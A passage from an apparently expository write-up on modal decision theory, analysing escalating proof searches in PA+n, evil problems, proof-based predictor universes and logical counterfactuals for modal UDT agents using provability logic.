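Stage 1 fails for a different reason. With no boxes in front, □^0φ is just φ, so PA would have to prove □φ ∧ ¬φ. But if PA proves ¬φ, it also proves □¬φ. Together with □φ this gives □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory can't do. The agent therefore always takes its default action, whatever the universe is like. (The comment mentions no default, but an agent whose searches can all fail needs one.)

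At rank 0 every search succeeds and the agent takes a_1. It takes a_1 again at rank 1 if a_1 yielded less than u_1 at rank 0, because □φ ∧ ¬φ then holds at rank 0. From rank 2 on no stage succeeds, so PA+2 proves that the agent takes the default.

Moving the negation outside the search doesn't rescue the rule. The agent would then check that PA proves □^nφ and that PA does not prove □^(n−1)φ. An oracle can determine whether PA proves each statement, but the two answers are always the same. PA is sound, so if it proves □φ, then □φ is true and PA proves φ. Conversely, if PA proves φ, it proves □φ. Adding or removing boxes therefore doesn't change whether PA proves a statement, so the number of boxes can't identify a stage.

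The boxes remove the wrong ranks. At rank r, □^nφ requires φ at every rank up to r−n, so each extra box removes a rank from the top of the range. However many boxes there are, the range eventually covers every rank as r grows. "PA+n proves φ" requires φ at the ranks from n to r−1, so raising n by one removes a rank from the bottom. Those low ranks, where PA or one of its first few extensions is inconsistent, are where an agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour in reality.

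### Counting theories instead of boxes

A workable version of the rule therefore uses the theories PA+n. The agent returns a_n at the first stage n where PA+n proves U()≥u_n and PA+(n−1) does not. The time of decidability of a true statement is the least n for which PA+n proves it. This is one more than the highest rank where the statement fails, or 0 if it never fails. For example, ¬□⊥ fails only at rank 0, so its time of decidability is 1.

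This rule defines an agent. It has a negation outside a box, but U occurs only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem applies. An agent with several actions needs several formulas that depend on each other, and *A primer on provability logic* notes that the theorem covers these too. The ranks therefore determine exactly one behaviour in each universe.

Both halves of the rule together give a simple test:

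**At rank r, stage n succeeds exactly when r ≥ n, the utility at rank n−1 is below u_n, and the utility at every rank from n to r−1 is at least u_n.**

At ranks below n, PA+(n−1) proves everything, including U()≥u_n, so stage n can't succeed. At rank n, PA+n still proves everything, but what PA+(n−1) proves depends only on what is true at rank n−1. So the agent takes a_n at rank n if no earlier stage succeeds and the utility at rank n−1 is below u_n. At rank 0 no stage can succeed, so the agent takes the default.

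The table uses the list (a_1, 10), (a_2, 10), (a_1, 8), where a_1 has value 8 and the default has value 0. It shows what happens for two possible values of a_2.

| Rank | Agent takes, if a_2 pays 0 | It gets | Agent takes, if a_2 pays 8 | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the default | 0 | the default | 0 |
| 1 | a_1 | 8 | a_1 | 8 |
| 2 | a_2 | 0 | a_2 | 8 |
| 3 and above | a_1 | 8 | the default | 0 |

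If a_2 yields nothing, the rule works as intended. Neither action yields 10, so the first two stages succeed only at their own ranks. At rank 3 the agent takes a_1 because the utility at rank 2 was below 8. It gets 8 from then on, so U()≥8 has time of decidability 3, matching the stage that lists a_1 with 8.

Raising the value of a_2 to 8 makes the agent lose everything. It now gets 8 at rank 2, which meets stage 3's threshold one rank too early. Stage 3 succeeds only if PA+2 doesn't prove U()≥8. But if the agent took a_1 at every rank from 3 on, it would get 8 at every rank from 2 on, and PA+2 would prove U()≥8. So stage 3 can't succeed, and the agent is left with the default.

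This can happen even when only one action has a good outcome, so it is not always a failure of injectivity caused by two actions with the same value. For example, take the list (a_1, 10), (a_2, 10), (a_2, 8), (a_1, 8), and suppose a_2 yields 8 while a_1 and the default yield 0.

| Rank | Utility one rank lower | Stage that succeeds | Agent takes | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | the default | 0 |
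| 1 | 0 | 1 | a_1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | a_2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | none | the default | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | a_1 | 0 |
| 5 and above | 0 | none | the default | 0 |

The agent takes a_2 at stage 2, where it is listed with a payoff of 10, but gets 8. This blocks stage 3, which lists a_2 with its actual payoff. Making every payoff different doesn't help. If a_1 pays 1 instead of 0, the agent takes the same action at each rank as it did before and still ends up with nothing. But if the last two pairs are swapped, the agent gets 8, because stage 3 now lists a_1 and the default payoff at rank 3 lets stage 4 succeed.

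### Which stages the clause blocks

These cases follow a general pattern in any universe that assigns a fixed payoff to each action. Call a pair *achievable* if its action pays at least the utility listed with it. Stage n has only one chance, at rank n:

- If the utility at rank n−1 is already u_n or more, stage n never succeeds.
- Otherwise the agent takes a_n at rank n, unless it has already settled on an earlier stage. If the pair isn't achievable, a_n pays less than u_n, and the stage fails at every later rank.
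- If the pair is achievable, a_n pays at least u_n, and the stage keeps succeeding.

The agent therefore chooses the first achievable pair whose listed utility is higher than the payoff of the action one rank earlier. If no pair passes this test, it takes the default. Whether a pair passes depends on the preceding action's payoff, which doesn't measure how good the pair is.

An easy repair is to leave every odd-numbered stage empty and put the pairs at stages 2, 4, 6 and so on. The agent then returns to the default at each odd rank unless it has already settled, so the payoff of one listed action can't block the next pair. In the example with one good action, the pair (a_2, 8) moves from stage 3 to stage 6. The agent gets 0 at rank 5, takes a_2 at rank 6, and keeps getting 8.

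With this change and a list that runs from high utilities to low ones, the agent gets the best available payoff if the list contains an action paired with that payoff. If the default action already gives that payoff, it blocks every pair with the same utility or a lower one, and the agent keeps the default. However, the "not earlier" clause is no longer useful, because an agent without it gets the same payoff and needs no empty stages.

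### Escalating search

The simpler agent returns a_n at the first stage n where PA+n proves U()≥u_n, without checking whether a weaker theory proves it too. An agent whose nth search uses PA+n performs an *escalating search*. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* introduces this idea for modal UDT, with statements that name the action, unlike U()≥u_n. A comment there explains that later stages can prove that earlier ones failed, because their theories prove the consistency of all the theories used before. An agent that searches plain PA at every stage can't do this.

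Suppose the universe is fair and each action's payoff is the same at every rank. Let k be the first stage whose pair is achievable. Then the agent takes a_k in reality. The proof works through the ranks in increasing order.

1. At rank n, PA+n proves everything, because there is no rank from n to n−1 to check. Stage n therefore succeeds at rank n, and the agent takes a_n unless an earlier stage succeeds too.
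2. At rank 1 there is no earlier stage, so the agent takes a_1.
3. Let n be at most k, and suppose the agent took a_m at every rank m from 1 to n−1. None of those pairs is achievable, so at rank m the agent got less than u_m. Stage m checks rank m, and so it fails at rank n. The agent therefore takes a_n at rank n.
4. By induction, the agent takes a_k at rank k, where it gets at least u_k. All earlier stages continue to fail at later ranks. Stage k checks only ranks from k on, where the agent has taken a_k and received at least u_k, so it succeeds at every later rank.

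If no pair is achievable, each stage fails in turn and the agent ends with the default.

Suppose the list runs from high utility to low and contains the best pair, which is an action with the highest payoff, listed with exactly that payoff. The best pair is achievable, so the agent stops there or earlier. If it stops earlier, the utility listed at that stage is at least as high as the best payoff, and the action pays at least the listed utility. The agent gets the best payoff in either case.

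The proof also uses rank in place of the missing name. The agent tries a_n at rank n, and PA+n is the first theory in the series unaffected by anything the agent did before that trial. A bad result at rank n rules out stage n without affecting any later stage.

The same argument works without ranks. Suppose a_1 yields less than u_1. If PA+1 proved U()≥u_1, it would also prove that this proof exists, that the agent therefore takes a_1, and that the agent gets less than u_1. PA+1 would then be inconsistent. PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, so PA+2 proves that stage 1 fails. In the same way, each later theory proves that the stages before it fail, up to the first achievable pair, (a_k, u_k). At that stage, PA+k can prove that if it proves U()≥u_k, then the agent takes a_k and gets at least u_k. Löb's theorem also holds for PA+k, so PA+k proves U()≥u_k.

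The proof that the agent acts on still comes from Löb's theorem, as it did in the derivation of the 5-dollar choice. This is harmless here because the agent's action yields at least the value stated in the proof, and the search has already rejected everything higher on the list.

The table compares three rules on the lists used so far and one shorter list. The default always pays 0.

| List | Payoffs | Plain PA at every stage | PA+n, with the "not earlier" clause | PA+n, without the clause |
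|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a_1, 10), (a_2, 8), (a_1, 8) | a_1: 8, a_2: 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| (a_1, 10), (a_2, 10), (a_1, 8) | a_1: 8, a_2: 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (a_1, 10), (a_2, 10), (a_1, 8) | a_1: 8, a_2: 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (a_1, 10), (a_2, 10), (a_2, 8), (a_1, 8) | a_1: 0, a_2: 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (a_1, 10), (a_2, 8) | a_1: 0, a_2: 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The clause was a reasonable precaution against crediting an action with a value that another action had secured. In the first row, the clause and the escalating theories both prevent the error that an agent makes when it uses plain PA. But in the third row, the agent with the clause does worse than one that searches plain PA throughout.

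### The order and contents of the list

Escalating search settles on the first achievable pair, so its choice depends heavily on the order of the list. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the agent lists taking the 5 with a utility of 5, then taking the 10 with a utility of 10. The first pair is achievable. At rank 1 the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and stage 1 succeeds at every later rank. The agent never reaches stage 2, where it would find the proof for taking the 10.

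The agent makes this mistake because it stops at the first good enough result, not because of a spurious counterfactual. PA+1 proves U()≥5, which is true and correctly describes what taking the 5 secures. If the list runs from best to worst, "good enough" at each stage means the best result that the agent hasn't yet ruled out.

A list in the right order can still be too short. Suppose it contains only (a_1, 10) and (a_2, 8), and a_1 yields 9. The agent rejects a_1 because it yields less than 10, then takes a_2 and gets 8. Adding (a_1, 9) between the two pairs would have given it 9. To avoid this, the agent can pair every action with every possible utility and sort the pairs by utility, as modal UDT does with its two loops. With m actions and n utilities this takes mn stages, and the last stage searches PA+mn.

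Within a group of pairs with the same utility, the order of actions no longer affects the utility the agent gets. If two actions both yield 8 and no action yields more, the agent takes whichever one it lists first with 8, and gets 8 either way. So when several actions secure the same value, the agent doesn't need to know which of them the proof was "about".

### Why a single strong theory isn't enough

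For modal UDT, one sufficiently strong theory is enough on every provably extensional problem, and plain PA is enough in the simplest universes. That isn't true of an agent that searches for unnamed values.

The last list in the table is (a_1, 10), (a_2, 8). In a universe where only a_2 yields any utility, an agent that searches plain PA takes a_1 at rank 0 and gets 0. From rank 1 on, PA can't prove U()≥10 or U()≥8, because both are false at rank 0, so the agent takes the default and gets 0.

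Searching PA+5 at both stages only delays this. At ranks 0 to 5, PA+5 proves everything and the agent takes a_1. At rank 6, what PA+5 proves depends on what happened at rank 5, where the utility was 0, so both stages fail. The same happens with PA+ℓ for any fixed ℓ. The agent can only prove values up to the payoff of the first action on its list, because it takes that action at the first rank that the theory's proofs depend on.

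| Rank | PA at both stages | It gets | PA+5 at both stages | It gets | PA+1, then PA+2 | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a_1 | 0 | a_1 | 0 | a_1 | 0 |
| 1 | the default | 0 | a_1 | 0 | a_1 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | the default | 0 | a_1 | 0 | a_2 | 8 |
| 6 and above | the default | 0 | the default | 0 | a_2 | 8 |

Success therefore depends on the difference in strength between the stages. PA+2 is much weaker than PA+5, but the agent that uses PA+2 at stage 2 succeeds because it used an even weaker theory at stage 1.

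Naming the actions removes this need. With the same list, modal UDT searches PA for a proof of "A()=a_1 → U()=10" and then for a proof of "A()=a_2 → U()=8". At rank 0 it takes a_1, which makes the first statement false there. The second statement is true at rank 0 because its premise is false, so the agent can act on it at rank 1. It takes a_2 and gets 8 at that rank and every later one. The material conditional makes spurious counterfactuals possible, but it is useful here because the statements about the agent's other actions remain true when it tries one action.

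The commenter was therefore right that the statement needn't mention the action. But if it doesn't, each stage needs its own theory, stronger than all those before it, whereas modal UDT can use one theory throughout. An agent can also use both names and escalating theories, and on the problems covered by the proof above, this gives the same payoff as escalating search without names. At rank n the agent again tries a_n, and a disappointing result makes the statement for that stage false.

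### Universes that pay differently at low ranks

The proof assumed that each action has the same payoff at every rank. A universe can be fair and still break this assumption if its payoffs depend on a fact about PA.

Suppose a_1 yields 0 if □□⊥ is true and 10 otherwise. In reality □□⊥ is false, so a_1 yields 10. But □□⊥ holds at ranks 0 and 1. Let a_2 yield 8 at every rank, and let the list be (a_1, 10), (a_2, 8). An escalating search that starts with PA+1 tries a_1 at rank 1, where it yields 0. Stage 1 fails from then on, so the agent takes a_2 and gets 8 instead of 10.

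Starting with a stronger theory fixes this. If the agent uses PA+2 at stage 1 and PA+3 at stage 2, it takes a_1 at ranks 0, 1 and 2. The agent keeps a_1 because what PA+2 proves depends only on ranks 2 and above, where a_1 yields 10, and not on the zeros at ranks 0 and 1.

More generally, if the universe's own boxes are nested at most d deep and the agent's action occurs only outside them, every payoff is fixed from rank d on. It is then enough to start the escalation at PA+d, or at PA+1 if d is 0. The agent tries each pair at a rank where the payoffs match the real ones, and the rest of the proof works as before. The optimality theorem for modal UDT has the same kind of requirement, since its ℓ also depends on the problem. Escalating search additionally needs stronger theories beyond the first one.

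Starting higher doesn't always work in universes where the agent's own action appears inside a box, such as those with a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes one such universe, in which an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating modal UDT.

### Two agents with different lists

Escalating search also has the synchronisation problem that the bargaining agents faced. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and both defect by default and use PA+n at stage n. Agent A's list is (defect, 3), (cooperate, 3), (defect, 2), (cooperate, 2), and Agent B's is (defect, 3), (cooperate, 2).

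| Rank | A | B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 4 and above | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

At rank 2 both agents cooperate. B is trying for a utility of 2 and gets it. A is still trying for 3, so it fails, and at rank 3 it moves to its next pair and defects. B gets 0 at that rank, which rules out its own last stage, so it defects by default. A can then prove neither that it gets at least 3 nor that it gets at least 2, so it also defects by default.

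Two copies of B cooperate from rank 2 on. Two copies of A cooperate at rank 2, defect at rank 3, and cooperate again from rank 4 on. In both games the players always choose the same action, so each action has a fixed payoff and the proof applies. When A meets B, the payoff of cooperating depends on which stage the other agent has reached.

B's list is A's without the two middle pairs. When A plays against a copy of itself, those pairs affect only what it does at a few low ranks, but against B they move A's attempt at mutual cooperation from stage 2 to stage 4. Fallenstein's bargaining scheme avoids this mismatch by having both agents number the deals the same way and skip unacceptable ones without renumbering the rest. B can also avoid it by moving its (cooperate, 2) to stage 4 and repeating (defect, 3) at stages 2 and 3. B then defects at ranks 2 and 3, A gets only 1 from defecting at rank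 3, and both agents cooperate from rank 4 on. If B left stages 2 and 3 empty instead, it would cooperate at ranks 2 to 4, because PA+4 proves everything at those ranks. A would get 3 by defecting at rank 3 and would defect again at rank 4, leaving B with 0, and both would defect from rank 5 on.

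## Universes that predict the agent by proof

The optimality theorem for modal UDT has two limits. No single theory is strong enough for every fair problem, and the theorem doesn't cover universes where the outcome depends on what some theory proves about the agent. In some of those universes, changing the agent's theory or the order of its proof searches doesn't help.

A rule for choosing actions is a *modal decision theory* if it refers to the universe only inside boxes. Modal UDT is one, and so is the rule "always take action 1". The action such a rule takes at rank r depends only on the outcomes at lower ranks, so if two universes have the same outcomes at every rank below r, the rule takes the same action in both at rank r. At rank 0 there are no lower ranks, so the rule takes the same action in every universe.

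### "Evil" problems

The LessWrong user drnickbone argued that every decision theory fails on some fair problem that a simple rival solves. Fallenstein later turned the argument into provability logic. Let T be any modal decision theory. T's evil problem computes which action T takes on that same problem, then pays 5 to any agent that takes this action and 10 to any agent that takes another. T gets 5, and an agent that always takes one of the other actions gets 10.

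T's action on its evil problem can be determined even though the problem is defined in terms of that action. When T is the agent, its action always matches itself, so it always gets 5. T therefore takes the same action, B, that it takes in a universe that pays 5 whatever happens. The evil problem then pays 10 if A()≠B and 5 otherwise. The agent's action occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional, even though the universe contains a copy of T's reasoning.

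Suppose T is modal UDT searching PA, with actions 1 and 2 listed in that order and outcomes 10 and 5. In a universe where the outcome is always 5, the two actions tie, so the agent briefly switches to action 2 before settling on action 1, as in the earlier example of a tie. The table also shows the results for modal UDT on the same problem when it searches PA+1.

| Rank | Searching PA, the agent takes | Action that pays 10 | Searching PA+1, the agent takes | It gets |
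|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 | 5 |
| 1 | action 2 | action 1 | action 1 | 10 |
| 2 | action 1 | action 2 | action 1 | 5 |
| 3 and above | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 | 10 |

Adding one axiom is enough to solve this problem. But modal UDT searching PA+1 has an evil problem too, which the version searching PA+2 solves, and so on. By the optimality theorem, each provably extensional problem has a theory strong enough to solve it, but the evil problems show that no single theory is strong enough for every problem.

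A reader of Fallenstein's version thought that evil problems rely on a computational trick. In drnickbone's original setting, a causal decision theorist could beat an updateless agent, but only by reasoning for longer. The updateless agent could do just as well if someone told it what its rival had decided. The extra axiom in the table serves a similar purpose. But the agent that always takes action 2 gets 10 without any reasoning, because it happens to suit this problem. It would do badly on its own evil problem, which rewards action 1.

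The same reader suggested that the agent could avoid the difficulty by choosing at random, provided the universe has no access to the result. This works in a universe that rewards any departure from a predicted action. But drnickbone had already described a harsher version, which offers at least three actions and rewards only the one that the decision theory is least likely to take. With three actions, the theory takes the rewarded one with probability at most a third, while a rival theory that always takes it gets the reward every time.

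### Paying for a proof

Each evil problem targets one decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found a pair of problems that defeats every modal decision theory. The universes are:

- Q_1 pays 10 if PA proves A()=1, and 0 otherwise.
- Q_2 pays 10 if PA proves A()=2, and 0 otherwise.

There are only two actions. An agent that always takes action 1 wins in Q_1, and one that always takes action 2 wins in Q_2, but no modal decision theory wins in both universes.

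PA proves only what holds at every rank, so the agent must take action 1 at every rank to win in Q_1 and action 2 at every rank to win in Q_2. But at rank 0 it takes the same action in both universes, so it cannot win in both.

LaVictoire proves the same point using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a decision theory won in both universes, PA would prove that the theory takes action 1 in Q_1 and action 2 in Q_2. PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the theory takes the same action in both, because every boxed formula in its definition is then true. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

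Modal UDT fails in one of these two universes, whichever action it lists first. If it lists action 1 first, it takes action 1 at every rank in Q_1 and gets 10. In Q_2, it takes action 1 at ranks 0 and 1 and action 2 from rank 2 on. Q_2 rewards action 2, but PA can't prove that the agent takes it, so the agent gets nothing. Listing action 2 first reverses the results. Searching a stronger theory doesn't help, because a search of PA+ℓ is still a boxed sentence and still succeeds at rank 0.

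Neither universe is fair, but LaVictoire considers Q_1 and Q_2 very straightforward problems, which differ from the fair ones only in predicting the agent's action by proof instead of running the agent. Modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma predict one another in the same way, so if unfairness excused the agent's failure here, it would also excuse failures in much of the work on modal agents.

### Does a stronger predictor make the pair winnable?

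A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asked what happens if the universes search PA+100 instead of PA. LaVictoire's proof then no longer works, because it shows only that PA+100 would prove the consistency of PA, which PA+100 does prove. The commenter soon decided that the new pair was trivial to win with an agent that does one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

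For the general case, suppose there are N actions and, for each action i, a universe that pays if and only if PA+M proves A()=i. The commenter tentatively proposed that one decision theory can win in all N universes exactly when M ≥ N−1. They also sketched a possible proof, based on the claim that if PA+m is inconsistent, a decision theory can take at most m+1 different actions.

The ranks show that the condition is wrong. To win in universe i, the agent must take action i at every rank from M upwards. At ranks 0 to M, "PA+M proves A()=i" holds vacuously, so all N universes give the reward at those ranks. The agent bases its choice at rank M on the same outcomes in every universe, so it takes the same action at that rank in all of them. It can therefore win in at most one universe, however large M is.

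The commenter's sketch is correct for a single universe. If PA+m is inconsistent, only ranks 0 to m remain, and an agent takes one action at each, so it takes at most m+1 actions. But winning in N universes requires N different actions at the same rank, which the sketch doesn't address. The bound also fails across universes. An agent can take action 1 at rank 0, then at rank 1 take action 2 if the universe paid at rank 0 and action 3 if it didn't, which gives three actions on two ranks.

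The agent the commenter had in mind fails for the same reason. It takes action 1 if PA proves U()=10 and action 2 otherwise, and the universes search for proofs in PA+1. In the universe that rewards action 2, U()=10 at ranks 0 and 1, so the agent takes action 1 at ranks 0, 1 and 2. It first takes action 2 at rank 3, where PA+1 can no longer prove that it does.

The same agent wins in both universes if that universe is changed to give its reward when PA+1 proves A()=2 *and* PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, every agent gets the same reward as before. But at rank 0 the changed universe gives no reward, while the universe that rewards action 1 still does. From rank 1 on, the agent finds that PA doesn't prove U()=10 and takes action 2. PA+1 proves that the agent takes action 2, so the agent gets 10.

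The agent thus lost because it couldn't tell the universes apart in time. If we may alter the payments at ranks below M in this way, the agent can use M payments to tell the universes apart, and these have 2^M possible sequences. One decision theory can then win in up to 2^M universes. For four actions, M=2 is enough, although the commenter's condition requires M=3.

### Two universes with a PA+100 predictor

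A predictor that searches a much stronger theory than the agent might be expected to get the agent's action right. LaVictoire conjectured something of this kind for escalating modal UDT, whose nth search uses PA+n. Let m be larger than the number of searches the agent makes, and let the universe pay according to the agent's action and what PA+m proves about that action. The conjecture had two parts:

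- The predictor is right: whatever action the agent takes, PA+m proves that it takes it.
- The agent takes the action that pays most among the cases where the predictor is right.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* uses a different universe to refute each part. In both universes, action 2 always has a payoff of 5. In the *surprise universe*, action 1 has a high payoff only if the predictor predicts action 2.

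```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA+100 proves "A()=2":  return 10
        otherwise:                 return 0
    otherwise:                     return 5
```

The agent lists action 1 first and tries the outcomes from 10 downwards. It goes through four searches:

1. PA+1 doesn't prove "A()=1 → U()=10". If it did, the agent would take action 1 and get 10. That happens only if PA+100 proves A()=2, which would then be false.
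2. PA+2 doesn't prove "A()=2 → U()=10". The agent would take action 2 and get 5.
3. PA+3 doesn't prove "A()=1 → U()=5", because action 1 never pays 5 and the agent would take it.
4. PA+4 proves "A()=2 → U()=5", and the agent takes action 2.

The predictor should therefore expect action 2, but PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes it. The post's argument uses a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent, which corresponds to rank 100. In this model, PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent and hence that PA+100 proves A()=2. So PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10", the agent's first search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1. Since A()=2 fails at rank 100, PA+100 can't prove it.

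In the *agreement universe*, the payments for action 1 are the other way round.

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA+100 proves "A()=2":  return 0
        otherwise:                 return 10
    otherwise:                     return 5
```

Here an agent that always takes action 1 gets 10, since PA+100 never proves that it takes action 2. Escalating modal UDT gets only 5. Its first search needs a proof in PA+1 that if the agent takes action 1, PA+100 doesn't prove A()=2. If there were such a proof, PA+1 could also prove that the search succeeds and that the agent takes action 1. PA+1 could then prove that PA+100 doesn't prove A()=2, and therefore that PA+100 is consistent. PA+1 is too weak to prove that, so the first search fails. The next two searches fail for the same reasons as before, the fourth succeeds, and the agent takes action 2.

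The full behaviour in both universes is as follows.

| Universe | Ranks | Agent takes | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| surprise | 0 to 100 | action 1 | 10 |
| surprise | 101 | action 1 | 0 |
| surprise | 102 and above | action 2 | 5 |
| agreement | 0 and 1 | action 1 | 0 |
| agreement | 2 | action 2 | 5 |
| agreement | 3 | action 1 | 0 |
| agreement | 4 and above | action 2 | 5 |

In the surprise universe, the agent takes action 2, as the second part of the conjecture requires. With a correct predictor, action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5. Only the universe's prediction is wrong. PA+102 proves that the agent takes action 2 in this universe, but using PA+102 as the predictor changes the universe, and the agent then settles only at rank 104. Whichever theory PA+m the universe uses, the agent settles at rank m+2, too late for PA+m to predict its action.

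In the agreement universe, the prediction is right, since PA+4 already proves that the agent takes action 2. The problem is that the agent chooses action 2, when a correctly predicted action 1 would yield 10, twice what the agent gets.

The post suggests a predictor that uses PA together with every true Π_1 sentence. A Π_1 sentence, such as "PA+n has no proof of φ", states that no number has a certain mechanically checkable property. The predictor could therefore prove which of the agent's searches fail. PA already proves that the successful ones succeed, so the predictor could always work out the action. No program can list all the true Π_1 sentences, but using them is no worse than giving the universe an oracle.

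Only the first part of the conjecture would then hold. In the agreement universe, the agent's first search would still fail, because PA+1 would have to prove that the new predictor's theory is consistent. That theory includes every true statement of consistency, so PA+1 would also be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. The agent would again take action 2 and get 5.

### What would this agent have got?

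Comparing the agent with one that always takes action 1 means replacing it with a different agent. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls this a physical counterfactual and contrasts it with a logical one, which is about what the same agent would have got if it had chosen differently. Both are third-person counterfactuals, because someone is judging an agent from outside. An agent that is still deciding what to do uses first-person counterfactuals.

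Modal UDT decides by logical counterfactuals, but the optimality theorem judges it by physical ones. Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares discussed the mismatch on the first morning of Easwaran's visit and chose physical counterfactuals because they seemed easier to reason about. The post thinks logical counterfactuals are closer to what matters and proposes a definition. Action i *leads to* outcome j if

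- PA proves "A()=i → U()=j", and
- PA doesn't prove A()≠i.

The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. An action i can fail to lead to any outcome in two ways. If PA proves A()≠i, there are "not enough counterfactuals", since the agent takes i in no model of PA. If PA proves neither A()≠i nor any outcome for i, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because i has different outcomes in different models.

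For the program that always returns Low, the definition gives no answer about High or Med, which is better than the procedure that assigned Med the best outcome. Under the definition, an agent isn't at fault for doing badly on an evil problem. Modal UDT searching PA gets 5 on its own evil problem at every rank, and it takes each action at some rank, so both actions lead to 5. A different agent would have got 10, but this one couldn't have done so by choosing differently.

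The post calls the agent and universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. Modal UDT searching for proofs in PA then takes an action that leads to the best available outcome. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, so the search finds no proof until it reaches the best of these outcomes.

The definition does not cover the 5-and-10 problem with the 10 listed first, because PA rules out taking the 5 and that action therefore leads to nothing. The post extends the definition slightly to include cases where PA proves that some action yields the best outcome on the list, since modal UDT then gets that outcome.

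### The odd counterfactuals of playing chicken

Fallenstein found a fully informative case in which modal UDT still seems to choose badly. There are two actions and three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and 10 otherwise.

Action 1 is the better choice. Any agent that takes it gets 10, because PA has no proof that the agent doesn't take it. But modal UDT searching PA takes action 2.

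Let χ be the sentence "if A()=1, then PA proves A()≠1". Fallenstein derives χ from Löb's theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves χ. If A()=1, then by χ action 1 pays 0, so PA proves "A()=1 → U()=0".
2. PA also proves "A()=2 → U()=5", so the agent's search stops there at the latest.
3. If the agent takes action 1, it must therefore have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5. Together with the proof that action 1 pays 0, this means that PA proves A()≠1.
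4. So if PA proves χ, χ holds. PA can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves χ.

The agent can't actually take action 1, because χ would then give PA a proof of a false sentence. It takes action 2 and gets 5. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5, and it doesn't refute either action. By the definition above, action 1 leads to 0, so the agent has made the best choice.

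Modal UDT goes wrong here because of the models it uses to value action 1. It assigns the action the utility that the universe yields in all models of PA in which the agent takes action 1. The chicken rule, which is built into the search order, ensures that such models exist. But in this universe, the only such models are those in which PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the agent takes it because of that proof. Action 1 yields 0 in exactly those models. The zero therefore describes what happens when the agent plays chicken, not what would happen if it took action 1 in normal circumstances.

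An explicit chicken rule doesn't change the result. The rule makes the agent take action 1 once, and the agent receives 0. It then compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2.

In the earlier problem that PA gets wrong, action 1 yielded 10 only if PA was consistent. The agent took action 1 at ranks 0 and 2 and got 5 and 10 respectively, so the counterfactuals were ambiguous, and that ambiguity was at least a warning. Here the counterfactuals are unambiguous, so there is no such warning.

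A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposed a more flexible definition, in which action i leads to j if, for some true modal sentence φ, PA + φ proves "A()=i → U()=j" but doesn't prove A()≠i. The reply was that consistency axioms ¬□^n⊥ are the only φ one needs to consider. The definition in fact has to be restricted to them, because allowing other sentences can make one action lead to two outcomes. In the problem that PA gets wrong, a true φ that excludes only rank 2 makes action 1 lead to 5, and a φ that excludes only ranks 0 and 1 makes it lead to 10. With consistency axioms alone, the definition correctly gives 10. Even this version gives 0 for Fallenstein's problem, because modal UDT takes action 1 at only one rank, so a consistency axiom either leaves that rank in place or makes A()≠1 provable.

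### Which theories fall for it

Fallenstein's proof covers only agents that search for proofs in PA. For an agent that searches in a stronger theory, one can write a matching problem that uses that theory. Whether such an agent solves the original problem depends on the order of the actions.

| Rank | PA, action 1 first | PA, action 2 first | PA+1, action 1 first | PA+1, action 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
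| 0 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 1 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 0 | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 |
| 2 | action 2, gets 5 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 10 | action 1, gets 0 |
| 3 and above | action 2, gets 5 | action 2, gets 5 | action 1, gets 10 | action 2, gets 5 |

An agent always gets 0 at the lowest rank where it takes action 1, because at that rank PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 and lists action 1 first, this happens at rank 0, which PA+1 excludes. At rank 1 the agent takes action 1 again and gets 10, and at every higher rank it can prove that action 1 yields 10.

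If the agent lists action 2 first, no theory PA+n is strong enough. At ranks 0 to n, every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 2. At rank n+1 it takes action 1 for the first time and gets 0, and at every later rank it takes action 2 again. For provably extensional problems, though, the consistency axiom in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* is enough whatever the order of the list.

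With only two actions, "A()≠1" means the same as "A()=2". Fallenstein's problem is therefore the agreement universe with PA in place of PA+100, and the same calculation applies to both. If the universe searches for proofs in PA+m and modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+n, the agent gets 10 exactly when it lists action 1 first and n is greater than m.

Escalating search can get 10 in Fallenstein's problem even if it checks action 2 first, but only if it tries action 1 twice. Suppose it looks for a proof of "A()=2 → U()=10" in PA+1, then of "A()=1 → U()=10" in PA+2 and again in PA+3. At rank 2 the agent takes action 1 for the first time and gets 0, so the search in PA+2 fails at later ranks. At rank 3 it takes action 1 again. PA can no longer prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the agent gets 10, and the search in PA+3 succeeds at every later rank.

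## Ranking statements by the length of their proofs

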